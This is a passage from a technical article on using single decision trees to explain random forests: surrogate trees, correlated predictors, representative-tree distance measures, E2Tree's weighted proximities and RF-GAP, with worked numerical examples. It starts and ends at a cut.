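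The forest itself may also contain false interactions, which a faithful surrogate will copy. In the simulations of *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), forests and XGBoost showed interactions even when the outcome was a plain weighted sum of uncorrelated predictors, while a neural network did not. The false interactions became more frequent and more severe as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.25 and 0.5. Some of these results come from 500,000 observations, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. The evidence comes mostly from plots of how individual predictions change with one predictor, and does not include a rate of false interactions.

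Iterative random forests look for combinations of predictors that repeatedly occur together on the trees' paths. *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017) tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors in correlated blocks of ten, where eight of the predictors jointly determined the outcome. At a correlation of 0.75, the method found the full combination only at its fifth iteration, along with many more false combinations than at lower correlation. The forests had often split on inactive predictors in place of the active ones correlated with them. If such substitutions can mislead a search across a whole forest, they can also mislead someone who reads one small tree.

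### Inputs that could not exist

Analysts who have few rows often generate more, as the Trepan and born-again methods do. If a method draws each predictor separately, the new rows lose the correlation between predictors.

For two independent standard normal predictors, the chance that X₁ is above 1 while X₂ is below −1 is 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about one in seven million. If an analyst generates 10,000 rows by drawing each predictor separately, about 250 will fall in this region, which corresponds to heavy cars with tiny engines. Real data would almost never have any rows there.

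The forest returns a prediction for every such row, but the training data contain no outcomes to check it against. Trees that split on X₁ send the row to a leaf with high values, trees that split on X₂ send it to a leaf with low values, and the forest averages their predictions. The result depends on how often the random draw of predictors favoured each variable, so it gives little information about cars.

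Drawing each predictor separately removes the near-ties, which can make the surrogate look more trustworthy than it is. With independent inputs and a forest that has learned 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂, the gains are proportional to 0.7² and 0.3², so X₂ achieves only 18% of the gain of X₁ instead of 92%. Repeated runs will agree on X₁ almost every time. The best possible R² for a tree that uses only X₁ also falls, from 0.98 on realistic inputs to 0.84 on independent ones. The analyst may then add splits on X₂ to recover the difference, and those splits will mostly describe what the forest predicts for cars that could not exist.

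Other ways of generating rows do less damage. The born-again recipe replaces one value in about half of the rows. With ten predictors, it replaces X₁ or X₂ in about 10% of all rows, so about one row in 400 falls in the corner where X₁ is above 1 and X₂ is below −1. Zhou and colleagues add a little random noise to real rows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for each predictor, a correlation of 0.9 falls only to 0.83. They leave the amount of noise adjustable so that an analyst can match it to the cases the model will be used on.

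Hall gives a similar warning about LIME, which fits a small surrogate around a single prediction, because a large proportion of its generated samples can be unrealistic. For a global surrogate, the analyst can limit the problem by measuring fidelity on real rows instead of generated ones, so that the score at least reflects the forest's behaviour on cases that occur.

### Equally faithful trees that disagree

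Measuring fidelity on real rows does not expose the other problems. An analyst could fit any of these three four-leaf trees to the earlier forest, which averages two predictors, X₁ and X₂, whose correlation is 0.9. The R² values come from the same normal-distribution calculations as before, not from an experiment.

| Tree | First cut | Later cuts | R² against the forest | What a reader would conclude |
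|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X₁ at 0 | X₁ at −0.98 and 0.98 | 0.838 | Only X₁ matters |
| B | X₂ at 0 | X₂ at −0.98 and 0.98 | 0.838 | Only X₂ matters |
| C | X₁ at 0 | X₂ at −0.95 and 0.95 | 0.840 | X₁ and X₂ interact |

All three conclusions are wrong, and any of the trees would pass the usual check. With ordinary sample sizes, chance would determine which tree scored highest.

R² cannot distinguish the trees because it depends only on the size of the prediction errors, which is the same for both trees over the whole dataset. Trees A and B still often give different predictions for the same row. If X₁ is 1.2 and X₂ is 0.8, the forest predicts 1.0, tree A 1.43 and tree B 0.43. Of the 0.16 that tree A misses, about 0.11 comes from having only four leaves and about 0.05 from leaving out X₂, but R² shows only the total. Larger trees would shrink the first part and make the second easier to see,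 but they would be harder to read.

Two trees can even make identical predictions on every possible input and still differ in which predictor seems to matter more. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree that predicts "yes" only when two conditions both hold. It can check either condition first. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the first split reduces the Gini impurity by 0.125 and the second by 0.25. Impurity-based importance is therefore twice as high for the lower predictor, while a reader who goes by position will think the upper one matters more. Swapping the order reverses both conclusions but changes no predictions, so the two trees score the same on any measure of fidelity.

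McTavish and colleagues counted how often this happens. They used an algorithm that lists every small tree whose score, based on its errors and number of leaves, is close to the best possible. On COMPAS, a reoffending dataset with seven predictors, the list had 12,785 trees on average, of which only 2,135 made different predictions. Removing the duplicates still leaves more than 2,000 trees that perform almost equally well. These trees predict the true outcomes rather than a forest's output, but the same argument applies to both.

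A tree's structure can vary while its predictions stay steady in medical data too. In *Beyond Point Prediction*, Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted decision trees to predict a blood marker for diabetes, using different subsets of data on 3,683 participants in a US health survey. They also ranked the nine predictors by how much a random forest used them. The single trees always used the forest's top two predictors and never its bottom two, but their use of the middle five varied from subset to subset. The trees' predictions were about as stable as those of a competing method that used the same seven predictors every time.

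Correlation may be part of the reason. The predictors include total cholesterol and non-HDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol, so the two must largely duplicate each other. Mairhöfer and colleagues did not test this explanation. They again fitted the trees to outcomes, so the experiment provides evidence about how trees choose among middling predictors but does not test surrogates directly.

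Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that if equally good models rank two correlated predictors in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of predictors. Their experiments mostly concern boosted trees and SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the predictors. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of a correlated pair flipped 48% of the time, and rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

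Correlated predictors should affect random forests less than single trees. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that two interchangeable predictors receive nearly equal shares of a forest's splits once it has enough trees. If so, the two predictors can tie in the forest, and the instability arises when the analyst reduces the forest to a single tree.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that having many equally good trees is an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that is easiest to interpret. Her argument is persuasive when the tree replaces the forest, but not when the tree is a surrogate for it. An engineer may find weight a more sensible predictor of fuel economy than displacement and pick the tree that splits on weight, but the forest's predictions will still depend on both.

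## Choosing or building a tree that represents the forest

Fitting a tree to the forest's predictions does not use the forest's own splits, but two other methods do. The most representative tree (MRT) is an existing tree selected from the forest, while an artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree assembled from the forest's splits. Mairhöfer and colleagues include both in their comparison of twelve methods.

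Both methods look for the tree that differs least from all the trees in the forest, so both need a measure of how different two trees are, called a distance or dissimilarity in the literature. This measure compares trees, whereas the dissimilarity matrix behind E2Tree compares observations.

### Distances between trees

Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012), in *Identifying representative trees from ensembles*, proposed three distances:

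- The split-variable distance counts the predictors that one tree uses and the other does not, and divides by the total number of predictors. With ten predictors, a tree that uses weight and displacement and a tree that uses weight and horsepower have two mismatches and a distance of 0.2.
- The shared-leaf distance counts the pairs of observations that one tree puts in the same leaf and the other separates, and divides by the number of pairs. It equals one minus the Rand index, so the two groupings of six cars compared earlier have a distance of 0.33.
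- The prediction distance is the average squared gap between the two trees' predictions for the same observations.

The most representative tree is the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 1,507 Medicare patients who had surgery for kidney cancer. Their 500 trees used ten predictors to predict whether the surgeon removed the whole kidney or only part of it. The two best trees by the split-variable distance used the same four predictors, but one had eight leaves and the other five. The two best by the prediction distance both used tumour size and age, but then one split on the patient's history of high blood pressure and the other on a score for other illnesses. The choice of distance therefore changes which tree a doctor would see, and two trees can be about equally typical in their predictions while using different predictors.

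The split-variable distance was also too coarse to pick a single tree. In the kidney data, 59 of the 500 trees tied for the smallest average distance, and in simulations with three to five predictors, more than half of the trees tied. The distance depends only on which predictors a tree uses, so a split at the root counts the same as one at the bottom of the tree.

A refinement, the weighted splitting variable distance, gives each predictor a usage score that depends on where the tree uses it. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* states the score as

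U(v) = (1 / L) · Σ 1 / 2^(l − 1)

The sum runs over all the tree's splits on predictor v. The root is at level l = 1, the splits below it are at level 2, and so on, and L is the level of the deepest split. A split's weight halves with each level. The distance between two trees is then the sum, over all predictors, of the squared differences in their scores:

d(T₁, T₂) = Σ (U₁(v) − U₂(v))²

The three four-leaf trees that fitted the same forest equally well each have one split at level 1 and two at level 2, so L is 2. Tree A splits only on X₁, so its score for X₁ is (1 + ½ + ½) / 2 = 1. Tree B has a score of 1 for X₂. Tree C splits on X₁ at the root and on X₂ twice below, so its score is ½ for X₁ and (½ + ½) / 2 = ½ for X₂.

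| Trees | Difference in U(X₁) | Difference in U(X₂) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The largest possible distance is 2, because a tree's scores never add up to more than 1. Different trees can also be at distance zero. A tree that reversed the order in tree C, with X₂ at the root and X₁ twice below, would have the same scores as C and so be at distance zero from it. The formula does not include cut points, so a tree that cuts weight once at 2,000 pounds and another that cuts it once at 4,000 are also at distance zero.

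Kronziel's *Measure pair-wise distances between trees of a random forest* implements all four distances in R. It calculates both split-variable distances from the trees alone but needs a set of observations for the other two.

### Noise splits in the most representative tree

An MRT has the advantage over a fitted surrogate that all its splits occur in the forest, but it also has all the chance features of a single tree. Banerjee and colleagues avoided the worst of these by letting every tree consider all predictors at every split, as in bagging, because they wanted to compare the trees on equal terms. In a random forest, each split is chosen from a random subset of the predictors. Kronziel points out in *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* that this subset may contain only noise predictors, in which case the tree has to split on one of them.

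This happens often when relevant predictors are few. Take a forest with 100 predictors and an mtry of 10, where four predictors determine the outcome and six others are correlated with one of the four. The chance that a draw misses all ten is

(90 · 89 · … · 81) / (100 · 99 · … · 91) ≈ 0.33

About a third of the trees make their first split on a noise predictor. The same odds apply at every later split, so a tree with seven splits has a 94% chance of containing at least one that had only noise to choose from. Choosing the most representative tree (MRT) by the weighted distance helps somewhat, since few other trees start with the same noise predictor and such a tree ends up further from the rest. But the method can only choose among existing trees, and nearly all of them contain noise splits.

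Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues (2024), in *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures*, warn that uninformative early splits invite misinterpretation. Readers take the top of a tree to be its most important part, but those splits may be due to chance in a single random draw. They propose building a new tree instead of choosing one from the forest.

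### Building an artificial representative tree

Kronziel, in *Generate artificial representative tree (art) for a random forest*, publishes the algorithm as R code. It works as follows.

1. Collect every split in the forest, that is, every combination of predictor and cut point, and delete duplicates.
2. If the analyst wishes, shorten the list by dropping unimportant predictors and keeping only a few cut points for each of the others.
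3. Turn each remaining split into a stump, a tree with one split and two leaves. Calculate each stump's average distance to all the forest's trees and keep the closest stump.
4. Try each split on the list at each leaf of the current tree, calculate the average distance of every resulting tree, and keep the closest.
5. Repeat step 4 until the best new tree is further from the forest than the current one, or equally far without a sufficient improvement in its error on the training data.

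The analyst can set a minimum leaf size or a maximum number of splits. When several candidates tie on distance, the algorithm keeps the one with the smallest error on the training data. Each leaf predicts the average outcome of the training observations that reach it, or their most common class.

Step 2 strongly affects the running time because a forest of 500 trees may contain thousands of different cut points on a single numerical predictor. The program can replace them with a few of their quantiles, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. With ten predictors, that leaves 30 stumps to compare with the forest. To drop unimportant predictors, the analyst can set how many to keep or use Boruta, an algorithm that tests whether a predictor is more important to a random forest than randomly shuffled copies of the predictors are. The ART then uses only splits on predictors that Boruta confirms.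 Boruta is designed to keep every relevant predictor rather than the smallest sufficient set, so a near-copy of a strong predictor will usually pass.

The code shows that an ART is not built from the forest alone. Boruta trains its own forests on the original data, and the leaf predictions and tie-breaks come from the true outcomes.

The tie-breaks decide more than one might expect. For the weighted distance, a little algebra shows that the average distance from a candidate tree to the forest is

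Σ (U(v) − Ū(v))² + constant

where Ū(v) is the forest's average usage score for predictor v, and the constant is the same for every candidate. The closest tree is therefore the one whose usage scores come nearest to the forest's averages. A stump has a score of 1 for one predictor and 0 for all the others, so the first split of an ART always goes to the predictor with the highest average score. All stumps on that predictor tie, whatever their cut points, and the training outcomes settle where to cut.

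Under the unweighted split-variable distance, adding a predictor to the ART changes the average distance by (1 − 2s) / p, where s is the share of the forest's trees that use the predictor and p is the number of predictors. The distance falls only if s is above one half. Apart from the compulsory first split, the ART therefore includes the predictors that more than half of the trees use, as far as the minimum leaf size allows, and leaves out the rest.

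### Near-copies count as strangers

Both rules treat each predictor as a separate candidate, which causes problems when several predictors carry the same information. For example, three stumps each split at zero on a different standard normal predictor. The first uses X₁, which determines the outcome (Y = X₁ + noise). The second uses X₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁ but no effect of its own. The third uses N, which is unrelated to the other predictors and the outcome. The distances follow from the definitions and the normal distribution.

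| Pair of stumps | Weighted split-variable distance | Shared-leaf distance | Prediction distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| X₁ and N | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| X₂ and N | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Under the weighted distance, all three stumps are as far apart as two trees can be. The stump on X₂, a stand-in for X₁, is therefore no closer to the X₁ stump than the stump on N, which is pure noise. The unweighted split-variable distance has the same defect, because every pair has two mismatches. The shared-leaf distance between the X₁ and X₂ stumps is half the distance between either and the N stump, because the X₁ and X₂ stumps send 86% of observations the same way. Among the six *Motor Trend* cars, the cuts on weight and displacement both isolate the Maserati, so their shared-leaf distance is zero, but their weighted distance is 2.

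Correlated predictors can divide a forest's splits among themselves, so that the MRT splits on a different predictor. Suppose every tree is a stump with its cut at zero. Three predictors, X₁, X₂ and X₃, are correlated at 0.9 with one another, and each appears in 20% of the stumps. An unrelated predictor Z appears in 25%, and the remaining 15% use irrelevant predictors. Although 60% of the stumps split on nearly the same quantity, a stump on X₁ has an average weighted distance of 1.6 to the forest, compared with 1.5 for a stump on Z, so the MRT splits on Z. With the shared-leaf distance, the averages are 0.30 for X₁ and 0.38 for Z, so the MRT splits on one of the three correlated predictors.

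An ART that minimises the weighted distance for this forest also splits first on Z, and its next three splits are on X₁, X₂ and X₃, one each. This improves on an MRT by showing that the forest uses all four predictors. But the tree suggests that Z is stronger than the other three, when the reverse is true.

The outcome can be worse with the unweighted distance. Suppose that every tree uses at least one of the three near-copies, but each copy appears in only 40% of the trees, while Z appears in 60%. The ART then leaves out all three copies, because none appears in at least half of the trees.

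The shared-leaf distance has limitations. At a correlation of 0.3, the distance between the stumps on X₁ and X₂ is 0.48, hardly different from noise. At high correlations, the distance reflects the similarity of X₁ and X₂, but one can still mask the other in the MRT. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of observations, so the calculation is slow on large datasets.

### Testing representative trees

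Kronziel's first results came from a few simple simulations that compared ARTs with trees fitted to the forest's predictions. The ARTs had a lower error on the true outcomes and a smaller share of splits on noise predictors, but the fitted trees reproduced the forest's predictions more closely. This is the same conflict between prediction fidelity and structural similarity, and it makes sense because the first ART experiments did not require the tree to imitate the forest's predictions at all when the distance compared split variables.

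The most thorough study, *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (November 2026), tests whether several representative trees work better than one. The researchers placed all the forest's trees on a two-dimensional map, with similar trees close together, and divided the map into k clusters. They then took one MRT or built one ART per cluster and averaged the trees' predictions. They compared these sets with the k best-ranked MRTs and with k randomly drawn trees, for every k from one to ten.

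One of the two simulations contained correlated predictors. The outcome was the sum of four predictors, X₁ to X₄, plus a little noise. Three other predictors had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁, and three had a correlation of 0.3 with X₂. The remaining 90 were irrelevant, though six of them were correlated with other irrelevant predictors. Each of the 100 repetitions used 1,000 training observations and a forest of 500 trees with an mtry of 10. With these settings, about a third of the draws of candidate predictors contain none of X₁ to X₄ or the six predictors correlated with them.

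The ARTs rarely used noise predictors, while the MRTs used them substantially more. The ARTs also used fewer of the four predictors that determined the outcome and fewer of the predictors correlated with them. The researchers attribute this to the ARTs being much shallower, which left less room for splits. Correlation could also have contributed, because X₁ shares the forest's splits with three close copies, while X₃ and X₄ have none. The published results give the use of the four relevant predictors only as a group, so they do not show whether X₁ was missing more often than X₃.

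In the second simulation, with eight relevant predictors, 92 irrelevant ones and no correlation, the ARTs covered more of the relevant predictors than the MRTs did. This was partly due to Boruta, which filtered the predictors available to the ARTs. When the ARTs could use all 100 predictors, they used more irrelevant ones, although their predictions hardly changed. The MRTs had no such filter, so the comparison tests the restrictions placed on the ARTs as much as it tests building a tree.

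The ARTs had higher fidelity to the forest in both simulations, particularly for small sets of trees. For the comparison on real data, the researchers kept the 19 of 33 public regression datasets on which the forest explained at least a modest share of the variance. On most of these, the MRTs instead matched the forest's predictions better, and they also had lower error on the true outcomes. The gap was small for single trees and wider for larger sets. The ARTs had fewer leaves.

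When k was large, sets of randomly drawn trees often came close to the MRTs, so much of the gain from using several trees comes from averaging them, however they are chosen. Banerjee and colleagues found something similar in 2012, when the most representative 10% of their kidney-cancer trees had an error of about 30%, against 34.5% for all 500. Their figures need some caution, because the full set of trees did worse than random guessing in one of their simulations, which made the full set an easy benchmark to beat.

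Building a set of ARTs took a median of about 12 minutes of processor time, both in the simulations and on the real data, while picking MRTs took less than a second. On five of the 19 datasets, at least one ART run exceeded the 15-hour limit, so the comparison excludes the ART results for those datasets. The ART results are therefore skewed towards datasets of manageable size.

When the researchers assigned the forest's trees to clusters at random instead of by similarity, the ARTs in the first simulation covered more of the four relevant predictors and fewer of the correlated ones. A likely reason is that the weighted distance treats trees that rely on X₁ and trees that rely on a copy of X₁ as very different, so it tends to put them in different clusters. Each cluster gets its own ART, and the copies then appear in the ARTs alongside X₁. Random clusters all resemble the whole forest, so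 their ARTs use much the same predictors. If that explanation is right, the measure's inability to recognise a copy as a substitute for X₁ is a handicap when choosing a single tree but something of an advantage when building a set, although the reader would still have to work out that two of the trees describe the same relationship with different predictors.

These results cover two correlation levels in one simulation with a linear outcome. The researchers measured only how much the predictions varied, and they leave the stability of the trees' structure and more complex correlation structures to future work.

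### Representative trees with prediction intervals

In September 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues turned the ART into a prediction model in its own right and added a measure of uncertainty to each leaf. They hold back some observations from training, send them down the finished tree, and subtract the leaf's prediction from each true outcome. The sorted errors give an interval for new cases in the same leaf. With 99 held-back observations in a leaf, the 95% interval runs from the leaf's prediction plus the second-lowest error to the prediction plus the second-highest. The same errors give the probability that the outcome exceeds a threshold, so one tree can predict a patient's blood marker for diabetes and the chance that it lies above the diagnostic limit. With fewer than 39 held-back observations in a leaf, the formula gives a 95% interval with no finite limits, and a few intervals in the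 experiments were unbounded.

On 21 benchmark datasets, the ARTs predicted about as well as ordinary trees of similar size, though ordinary trees were slightly ahead on a few. On almost all 21 datasets, the ARTs were more consistent in the predictors they used, but in the simulation with predictors correlated at 0.3, the two kinds of tree were about equally consistent.

The ART was also the method that used the same seven predictors every time in the blood-marker data. Mairhöfer and colleagues used the unweighted split-variable distance there. The majority rule explains the result well, because these seven were exactly the predictors on which the forest split most often. They included both total and non-HDL cholesterol, and a reader who did not know how closely the two are related would take them for separate findings.

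## Turning shared leaves into a dissimilarity matrix

The shared-leaf distance compares two trees by checking every pair of observations. We can also use shared leaves to compare two observations by checking every tree in the forest. Breiman defined the proximity of two observations as the share of trees that put them in the same leaf. If a Mazda and a Volvo share a leaf in 350 of 500 trees, their proximity is 0.7.

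Proximity can be used to compare rows whose columns have different units. TensorFlow's tutorial *Proximities and Prototypes with Random Forests* gives the example of a table of animals, where measuring how similar a cat is to a spider requires deciding how a difference in weight compares with a difference in the number of legs. A forest's splits determine this. A difference between two observations counts only if it sends them to different leaves, so predictors that the forest never uses do not count.

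Explainable Ensemble Trees (E2Tree), developed by Massimo Aria, Agostino Gnasso and colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II, starts from a weighted version of this proximity. It grows a single tree by keeping observations in the same node if the forest often groups them together. The weighted proximities of all pairs of observations form a co-occurrence matrix O, and subtracting them from one gives a dissimilarity matrix D. Both matrices have one row and one column per observation and none for the predictors, although Aria and colleagues claim that D also accounts for associations between predictors.

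### Weighting the shared leaves

Breiman's proximity counts every shared leaf equally. E2Tree gives each leaf a weight W between 0 and 1 that measures how well the leaf fits its observations. For observations i and j,

O_ij = (sum of W over the trees where i and j share a leaf) / max(total W of i, total W of j)

The total for i is the sum, over all trees, of the weights of the leaves that contain i. The dissimilarity is D_ij = 1 − O_ij.

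A forest of four trees and three observations is enough to show the calculation.

| Tree | Leaves, with their weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B} 0.9 and {C} 0.8 |
| 2 | {A, B} 0.7 and {C} 0.9 |
| 3 | {A} 0.8 and {B, C} 0.6 |
| 4 | {A, B, C} 0.5 |

A's leaves have weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 2.9. The totals for B and C are 2.7 and 2.8. A and B share a leaf in trees 1, 2 and 4, with weights that add up to 2.1, so O_AB is 2.1/2.9.

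| Pair | Breiman's proximity | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2.1/2.9 = 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A and C | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.5/2.9 = 0.17 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.1/2.8 = 0.39 | 0.61 |

The weights change the proximity of A and C the most in relative terms, because the only leaf they share has the worst fit in the forest. The leaves that separate two observations matter too, and a separation lowers proximity more when those leaves fit well. If the leaf that holds A alone in tree 3 had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.8, A's total would fall to 2.2 and O_AB would rise to 2.1/2.7, or 0.78.

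Most pairs of observations in a real forest are far apart. In *E2Tree*, a doctoral thesis on the method (Gnasso, 2025), the average dissimilarity over all pairs was 0.73 for 105 iris flowers and 0.80 for 397 breast tumours. This average depends on the forest's settings as well as the data. If every leaf of a tree holds five of 278 cars, each car shares its leaf with four of the other 277, so the average pair shares a leaf in only 1.4% of such trees.

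### Leaf weights for classes and numbers

For a categorical outcome, the weight is the share of the leaf's observations that belong to the class the leaf predicts. If a leaf predicts "benign" and four of its five tumours are benign, its weight is 0.8.

A numerical outcome needs a different measure. E2Tree uses the leaf's mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the outcomes in the leaf and the leaf's prediction, and scales it:

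W = 1 − MSE / ((range² / 9) · (n_leaf / n))

The range is the largest outcome minus the smallest, n_leaf is the number of observations in the leaf, and n is the number in the whole dataset. If the result is negative, the weight is zero.

The term range²/9 comes from a theorem about the variance of unimodal distributions, which have a single peak and fall away on both sides of it. Jacobson (1969), in *The Maximum Variance of Restricted Unimodal Distributions*, showed that a unimodal distribution between a and b has a variance of at most (b − a)²/9. Seaman, Odell and Young (1985), in *Maximum variance unimodal distributions*, gave a new proof that no smaller limit holds for all such distributions. A distribution reaches the limit if a third of its values equal the minimum and the rest are spread evenly over the whole range.

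The limit fails for outcomes with two peaks. If half the cars in a dataset got 15 miles per gallon and half got 35, the variance would be 100, while range²/9 would be only 44. Without the assumption of a single peak, the highest possible variance is range²/4.

For small leaves, however, the last factor in the formula matters much more than the choice between 4 and 9. The Auto MPG cars range from 9.0 to 46.6 miles per gallon, so range²/9 is 37.6²/9, or about 157. Gnasso trained a forest on 278 of them. If those 278 cars cover the full range, a leaf with five of them has a weight of zero as soon as its mean squared error exceeds

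157 · 5/278 ≈ 2.8

This corresponds to a typical error of 1.7 miles per gallon. The next table shows how the limit rises with leaf size, and what weight a leaf would have with a mean squared error of 4 (a typical error of two miles per gallon).

| Cars in the leaf | Error at which the weight reaches zero | Weight if the error is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 0.65 |
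| 50 | 28.3 | 0.86 |

Regression forests typically have leaves of about five observations, because programs commonly stop splitting at that size. Gnasso's forest had a mean squared error of about 8 on cars its trees had not trained on. Many of its small leaves therefore probably have a weight of zero, although the thesis does not report how many.

The thesis does report the weights, calculated with the same formula, for the leaves of the finished explanatory tree. Seven of the 14 leaves have a weight of 0.00. Together, these seven contain 113 of the 278 cars, and one of them holds 31.

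The formula can also give more weight to a large, loose leaf than to a small, tight one, even though sharing the small, tight leaf is better evidence that two cars are similar in the forest. Five cars whose outcomes typically differ from their average by 1.8 miles per gallon get a weight of zero for sharing a leaf, while 50 cars whose outcomes typically differ by 3.7 get a weight of about 0.5. A rival proximity called KeRF (kernel random forest) instead gives small leaves more weight by dividing each shared leaf's contribution by the number of observations in the leaf.

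The problem gets worse as the dataset grows if the leaves stay the same size. With 10,000 cars and the same range, the weight of a leaf of five would fall to zero once its error reached 0.08, a typical gap of 0.3 miles per gallon. O would then depend mainly on leaves whose outcomes happened to be almost identical. If all of an observation's leaves had a weight of zero, the formula would divide zero by zero when comparing that observation with itself or with another such observation.

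The range is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one car that gets 60 miles per gallon would raise the limit for a leaf of five from 2.8 to 5.2, even though the leaf itself would be unchanged.

Aria and colleagues mention an alternative that divides the leaf's squared error by the absolute value of its prediction. This removes the penalty for small leaves, but the weight then depends on the units. A leaf that predicts 16 miles per gallon with a squared error of 4 has a weight of 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. In kilometres per litre, the same leaf has a weight of 0.89. The weight is also undefined for a leaf that predicts zero.

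### In-bag and out-of-bag observations

An observation is in-bag for a tree if the tree's bootstrap sample includes it, and out-of-bag if not. Breiman's proximity and E2Tree both ignore this distinction. In the April 2025 version of the E2Tree package, the source file that calculates D, *R/createDisMatrix.R*, sends every training observation down every tree.

In a fully grown classification tree, the in-bag observations in each leaf all belong to one class, so if the weights counted only those observations, they would all be 1 and O would equal Breiman's proximity. The weights fall below 1 because they also count out-of-bag observations, some of which belong to other classes.

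It also biases the proximities themselves, as *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) points out. Two in-bag observations of different classes cannot share a pure leaf, however similar they are, because the tree has used their recorded classes to separate them. An observation is in-bag for about 63% of the trees, so both members of a pair are in-bag for about 40%. Two patients with almost identical measurements but different diagnoses can therefore have a proximity of at most about 0.6, whereas two with the same diagnosis can reach 1. The same separation lowers the ceiling for O, though to a somewhat different value because O uses weights.

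Rhodes and colleagues tested how much this matters by predicting each observation's outcome from the other observations' outcomes, with the proximities as voting weights. If the proximities described the forest well, these predictions would match the forest's own. On a sonar dataset, the forest misclassified 16.9% of the training observations when only out-of-bag trees voted. Breiman's proximities misclassified only about 2%, making the two classes look far easier to separate than they were for the forest. Over 19 datasets, the error of Breiman's proximities differed between training and test data by an average of 9.2 percentage points. A surrogate fitted to the forest's predictions on its training rows has the same weakness.

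One remedy is to count only the trees for which both observations are out-of-bag. This removes the bias but leaves only about 13.5% of the trees for each pair, or 68 out of 500, which makes each proximity noisier. Rhodes and colleagues found that the resulting predictions still did not match those of the forest, and the error rates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the forest's.

### RF-GAP

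Rhodes and colleagues propose random forest geometry- and accuracy-preserving proximities (RF-GAP), which reproduce the forest's out-of-bag predictions when used as weights. To compare observation i with observation j, RF-GAP uses only the trees for which i is out-of-bag. In each of these trees, it calculates j's share of the in-bag observations in i's leaf, counting repeated bootstrap draws. The proximity is the average of these shares.

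Suppose car P is out-of-bag in two trees. In the first, its leaf contains car Q twice and car R once. In the second, its leaf contains R once and car S once. Q gets 20 miles per gallon, R 26 and S 30.

| Car | Share in tree 1 | Share in tree 2 | RF-GAP proximity to P | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 20 |
| R | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 26 |
| S | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 30 |

The first tree predicts 22 for P and the second predicts 28, so the forest's out-of-bag prediction is 25. The average of the three cars' outcomes, weighted by their proximities, is 20/3 + 26 · 5/12 + 30/4, which is also 25. The two results always agree for regression because a tree's prediction is an average over the in-bag observations in a leaf, and RF-GAP only changes the order of the additions.

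For classification, the proof requires pure leaves. Suppose three trees classify a tumour. In two, its leaf is 51% benign, and in the third, its leaf is entirely malignant. The forest votes two to one for benign, but the RF-GAP weights add up to 66% for malignant. Fully grown trees avoid the problem because their leaves are pure, and in the 19-dataset test RF-GAP matched the forest's error rates almost exactly. Rhodes and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random tie-breaking.

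RF-GAP also had the lowest error on every dataset when Rhodes and colleagues deleted between 5% and 50% of the values and used proximities to fill them in. In *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025) used RF-GAP to find the training cases closest to a new case, then built a prediction interval from the forest's errors on those cases. About 200 neighbours were generally enough to achieve the intended coverage.

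An analyst could not substitute RF-GAP directly for O. RF-GAP is asymmetric, so P's proximity to Q usually differs from Q's proximity to P, although averaging the two fixes this. Its scale also differs, because each observation's proximities to the others add up to 1. Among 278 cars the average is therefore 0.0036, and subtracting values this small from 1 would make nearly every pair look equally dissimilar.

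O is only one of several summaries of which observations a forest groups together, and unlike RF-GAP, it comes with no guarantee that the forest's predictions can be recovered from it. This limits what a good match with O can prove, although Aria, Gnasso and Iorio (2026), in *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality of Explainable Ensemble Trees*, describe O as the "ground truth" that the single tree should reconstruct. A tree could reproduce O closely and still inherit the effects of O's leaf weights and of the in-bag observations.

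### The cost of comparing every pair

A dissimilarity matrix for n observations has n² entries, which for 278 cars is a trivial 77,000 or so. Gnasso reports that calculating D took an average of 0.40 seconds for Auto MPG and 0.57 seconds for a dataset of Boston house prices. Parallel processing cut both times by about a third.

The matrix has n² entries, so it quickly becomes too large for memory. In *RFX*, a description of a random forest program, Kuchar (2025) calculates that a full proximity matrix for 100,000 observations needs 80 gigabytes, and puts the limit for a typical workstation at about 60,000 observations. If the time also grew with n², Gnasso's 0.40 seconds would become 14 hours at 100,000 observations. Kuchar's program compresses the matrix to a few megabytes, but the result is approximate.

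Much of this work is unnecessary, because most pairs in a large dataset rarely or never share a leaf. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows how to skip those pairs without approximation. The method represents each observation as a list with one entry for every leaf in the forest. The only nonzero entries are for the leaves where the observation lands, one per tree. To compare two observations, the program multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so only shared leaves contribute.

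The amount of work is then proportional to

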